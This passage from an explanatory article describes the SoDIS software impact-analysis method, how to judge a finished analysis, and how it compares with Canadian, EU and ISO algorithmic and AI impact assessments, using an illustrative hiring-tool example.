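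Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist at the University of Waikato, responded in the same issue of the journal with *Discussion on Article 1* (Keegan, 2006), a two-page Māori perspective on bicultural software development. Teams could usefully copy this by inviting someone from an affected community to write a response and attaching it, unedited, to the finished SoDIS.

The underlying problem extends beyond SoDIS. In a Waikato thesis that Keegan co-supervised, Taia (2025) argues that standard Western methods give developers workflows for building software but no guidelines for building Indigenous software.

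### Who took it up

SoDIS proved well suited to teaching. Gotterbarn and Clear suggest using it in courses on software engineering, project management and professional ethics, and in students' own development projects. Students have time to spend a day on questions that a company might skip, and they learn to look for people whom the specification leaves out. Even if a class exercise teaches them this, it does not show that SoDIS improves commercial software.

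The method's developers also proposed certifying analysts, though the proposal has left little trace. A certificate could show that somebody had learned the procedure. An employer would also want to know whether certified analysts find more real harms than other careful people do, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The program doesn't seem to have lasted either. The Software Development Research Foundation published the program's user manual in 2002, and the copy Gotterbarn showed that year was an evaluation version for Windows with patents pending. It is unclear whether the foundation still exists, and there is no obvious sign of a current version. A team that wants to do a SoDIS today will probably have to build its own spreadsheet.

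### Signs of a careful analysis

Someone who has to judge a finished SoDIS can look for these signs:

- The list of stakeholders includes people with no business connection to the buyer or the supplier, and the analyst explains why it stops where it does.
- Answers differ between stakeholders. If everyone has the same answer to nearly every question, the analyst has probably been pressing the "No for all stakeholders" button.
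- Each concern describes who would suffer and how. "Possible privacy issues" is a bad sign.
- The analyst marks guesses as guesses, and has asked at least some of the people facing the most serious harms.
- Some concerns involve more than one task.
- The buyer and the supplier have agreed who will deal with each harm and who will pay.
- The remedies appear in the project plan with names and dates, and at least one task is different because of the analysis. If nothing in the plan has changed, the team either had an unusually harmless project or did the SoDIS for show.

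## How SoDIS compares with algorithmic and AI impact assessments

SoDIS is a kind of impact assessment, a structured study, done before a decision, of how a project or system would affect people. Since the late 2010s, governments and standards bodies have introduced impact assessments for algorithms and AI. These resemble SoDIS so closely that a reader might assume they descend from it.

### Descent or resemblance

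Algorithmic and AI impact assessments probably don't derive from SoDIS. The best-known early proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, came from the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. They wanted public agencies to assess automated decision systems before acquiring them, publish the results and invite comments. They write that their framework draws directly on impact assessments in environmental protection, data protection, privacy and human rights. They don't list software engineering, although Gotterbarn and Rogerson had presented SoDIS about twenty years earlier.

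In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (2023), Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues found 38 assessments among 181 documents. The 38 had begun to converge but still differed in content, structure and implementation. Stahl may well have known about SoDIS, because he later directed the De Montfort centre that Rogerson had run, but this doesn't show that SoDIS influenced any of the 38.

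Even people close to the subject seem to have overlooked SoDIS. In *Highlighting Ethical Dilemmas in Software Development*, Li and Balasubramaniam (2024) describe a newer tool, a project management board that flags ethical issues on individual tasks. They presented it at ETHICOMP, a conference series that Rogerson co-founded, and they cite Gotterbarn's work on codes of ethics but not SoDIS. Twenty-one people with experience of software development tried the prototype, and all agreed that it supports training in ethics, 14 strongly and 7 somewhat. Like the SoDIS trials, this shows that people found the tool useful, but not whether it finds real harms.

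SoDIS and the newer algorithmic and AI impact assessments both descend from the environmental impact statement and share its basic structure, but nobody seems to have documented any influence between them.

### Three current instruments

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or help make an administrative decision, such as granting a benefit or appointing a civil servant. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rule covers about 97 institutions and applies to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It includes simple rule-based programs as well as AI, if they replace or assist human judgement.

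In the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed it to 2 December 2027. If a system is already in use by then, the Act will generally cover it only after a significant change to its design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

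The third instrument is ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. The American grant for SoDIS had aimed to prepare the method for adoption into standards of this kind, but the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) and its partner IEC did not publish this one until May 2025. The standard offers guidance to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

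| | SoDIS | Canada's assessment | EU Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The team's own choice | A plan to automate an administrative decision, wholly or partly | First use of certain high-risk AI systems, from 2 December 2027 | The organisation's own choice |
| Who does it | An analyst or a group, usually the developer's | The federal department | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | The organisation that develops or uses the system |
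| Unit examined | One task and one stakeholder at a time | The whole system and the decision it supports | The use of the system in a particular process | The whole system, including unintended uses |
| Are affected people consulted? | Not required | The form includes questions about consultation, but a project can score well without it | Not required by Article 27 | The guidance covers identifying affected people; no legal duty to consult them |
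| How severity is rated | Critical, significant or minor, by the worst possible harm | Points, which convert into four levels | No scale in Article 27 | The organisation sets its own scale |
| Is it published? | Not required | Yes, the final version | The authority gets the results; public authorities also register a summary | No legal duty |
| What follows from a bad result | The team changes, deletes or adds a task | Stricter rules, for example on peer review and human involvement | The organisation plans its response and a way to complain; Article 27 doesn't itself forbid use | An internal approval decision |

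### Tasks, systems and scores

Canada's form has 106 questions, 65 about risk and 41 about safeguards. It takes far less work than a SoDIS, which needed 2,560 answers for the small school filter. It also makes some combined harms easier to see, such as the harm from storing both login and voting times, because a department describes all of a system's data in one place.

A description of the finished system can easily leave out harm that happens during development. For example, volunteers who test an early version are not clients of the finished system, but a SoDIS would cover them.

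The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also produces a score, with up to 169 points for risk and 75 for safeguards. A project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". If its safeguards earn at least 60 points, or 80% of their maximum, the department may take 15% off the risk score. This leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II, "moderate impact".

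The score gives a government a way to sort systems so that it can apply stricter rules to riskier ones, which SoDIS doesn't offer, but it has odd effects. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 75 safeguard points, so a department could get none of them, earn the other 65, and still qualify for the reduction. When a department doesn't know an answer, it has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for safeguards, because a department shouldn't get credit for something it can't confirm, but for risks it means that knowing less about a system can make it look safer. A SoDIS analyst would rate the same uncertainty by the worst harm that could result.

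### Developers and buyers, private records and public ones

The analyst in a SoDIS normally works for the developer, when the plan is still fairly easy to change. Canada comes close to this by requiring an assessment at the start of the design phase and another before the system goes live. The European assessment comes later and is the job of the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system and has often bought it from somebody else. The deployer can train its staff, restrict how they use the system or refuse to use it, but it usually can't change the data the supplier used to build the system.

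Article 27 also focuses more on responding to harm than SoDIS does. The consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, requires the deployer to identify the people likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and to describe how humans will oversee the system. The deployer must also state what measures it will take if the risks materialise. A SoDIS entry that listed only such measures would be incomplete, because its remedy is supposed to change the project before harm occurs. Other parts of the AI Act require suppliers to reduce risks in advance, so this criticism applies to Article 27 and not to the whole Act.

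Because SoDIS is voluntary, the teams most likely to use it are those that already worry about outsiders. A legal duty reaches other teams too, but it may lead people to fill in forms with as little thought as possible. A recent European change, the Omnibus, could encourage this by letting a deployer copy or refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which European law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. An employer might have written ten careful pages about how long it keeps CVs but only one vague sentence about whether its software ranks people fairly. It could then complete the form by copying both, without assessing fairness any further.

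The Canadian system is clearly better on publication. Departments have to put the final assessment on a government website, where a rejected applicant, a journalist or a rival expert can look for mistakes. People outside a company won't normally see its SoDIS. Keeping the record private may make it franker, since an engineer may hesitate to write "this could ruin someone's career" in a document that the person's lawyer can download. A team could get some of both benefits by keeping detailed working notes private and publishing a summary of each serious concern and its remedy.

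Canada does less than Reisman and colleagues proposed. They also wanted outside researchers to have access after a system goes live, and affected people to have a way to challenge an inadequate assessment.

### An example: ranking job applicants

This example and its figures are illustrative. A company is building a tool that ranks job applicants for a large private employer. One task in the plan is "Select the training data", which means choosing the past records the tool will learn from to recognise a good applicant. One stakeholder is the rejected applicant, who is neither the customer nor the user.

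The team intends to use the employer's hiring records, which cover 800 men and 200 women with similar qualifications. The employer hired 160 of the men (20%) and 20 of the women (10%). When the analyst asks whether this task might discriminate against the rejected applicant, the answer is yes, because a tool that learns to predict whom the employer would have hired will probably learn to prefer men. The analyst can work this out from the plan, before the team trains the tool.

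One remedy is to change the task, so that trained assessors re-mark a sample of the old applications without seeing names or sex, and the team trains the tool on their marks. Another is to add a task to compare, before release, how the tool ranks men and women with similar qualifications. SoDIS works best in cases like this, where the question is simple, the customer could easily forget the stakeholder, and the answer leads to work the team can schedule.

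Suppose the team instead just deletes each applicant's sex from the records. An analyst might accept this and answer no. But the tool could still learn to mark applicants down for career breaks, which are more common among women. In ordinary software, a programmer would have to write a rule to do this, and the rule would probably appear in the requirements, where the analyst would examine it during a SoDIS. Here the rule emerges from training, and the team may not know about it unless somebody tests for it.

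Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers corrected how the tool treated the terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

An analyst can partly repair SoDIS by treating each behaviour found in testing as a new item and asking the questions again. A behaviour such as "ranks people with career breaks lower" is easy to examine once somebody has measured it. The method already repeats the analysis at each phase, so this is a natural extension.

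Changes after release are harder to assess with SoDIS, because the last of the Project Auditor's three phases is the detailed plan. Suppose the employer gets 200 applications, interviews the 20 that the tool ranks highest, and retrains the tool every year on the results. The employer never finds out how the other 180 applicants would have done, so if the tool wrongly ranks an excellent applicant 150th, next year's data won't show the mistake, and the tool will keep being retrained on choices it helped to shape.

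No form filled in before release can deal with this fully. Matias and Wright (2022) conclude in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that nobody can yet reliably predict or assess how adaptive algorithms and human behaviour will affect each other. Watkins, Moss and colleagues note in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that people who assess a system in advance have to rely on evidence such as earlier uses and its behaviour in tests. Canada and the EU at least require later updates. Canadian departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, while a European deployer must update its assessment when it considers any part out of date. Gradual drift could still go unaddressed under the European rule, since the deployer has to notice it first.

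Neither law would require this employer to do an assessment. The Canadian rule would apply if a federal department used the tool to screen CVs, and Article 27 would apply to a public hospital in the EU but not to most private employers. The AI Act does require private employers to tell applicants when they use such a system on them. Applicants who know about the tool can complain, but that is a poor substitute for someone having considered the training data.

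### What Gotterbarn and Rogerson did next

Gotterbarn later helped write a rule that deals with this problem. He chaired the task force, which included Rogerson, that wrote the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. Under Principle 2.5 of the code, computing professionals should thoroughly evaluate computer systems and their impacts, including possible risks, and take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning. If a system's future risks cannot be reliably predicted, professionals should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed."

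This rule goes further than the original SoDIS, which relies on a careful person being able to foresee the harm from a plan. It is also stricter than Article 27, which has no rule against using a system whose risks nobody can predict. However, a professional code has little force against an employer who ignores it, and the ACM code doesn't prescribe SoDIS or any other procedure. A committee wrote the code after consulting ACM's members, so it is only indirect evidence of what Gotterbarn or Rogerson thought about AI.

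Gotterbarn had also kept working on what specifications leave out. *A Professional Approach to Risk Management* (Gotterbarn, 2016), published in *ACM Inroads*, a magazine for computing teachers, presents a "missing use case" exercise. A use case describes how someone uses a system to get something done, and developers often build their requirements from a set of them. For the ranking tool, the obvious ones would be "recruiter views the ranking" and "recruiter invites an applicant". A team could easily forget "rejected applicant asks for an explanation" and build a tool that can't give one. Looking for missing use cases takes much less time than a SoDIS, and it suits a team that will never answer thousands of questions.

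### Whether assessments change what gets built

Recent research is of limited help with this question because much of it is about process or paperwork. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes an assessment that academics and a global company developed together. They examined a first batch of algorithms from selected business units by conducting interviews, reviewing documents and looking for gaps in the company's practices. They aimed to learn and to produce recommendations, which may be a good way to start but does not in itself change any algorithm.

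An earlier study, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), tested the report itself. Researchers developed a new template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Participants found that the resulting report gave more complete information than a baseline report and covered the system's parts and impacts more broadly. A complete report should make problems easier to spot, but a better template doesn't change the deadlines, money and authority to delay a release that determine whether anyone fixes them.

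Stahl and colleagues conclude from their review that AI impact assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. Gotterbarn valued that too, but he also expected the project plan to change as a result of the assessment.

Europe can't provide much evidence about Article 27 before the duty starts in December 2027. Canada could provide evidence about its own assessment now, because departments complete it at the start of design and again before the system goes live. They only have to publish the second version. If they also published the first, researchers could see which risks had gone down and which safeguards the department had added. The researchers would then need to interview the teams, because a department might have made the same changes without filling in the form.
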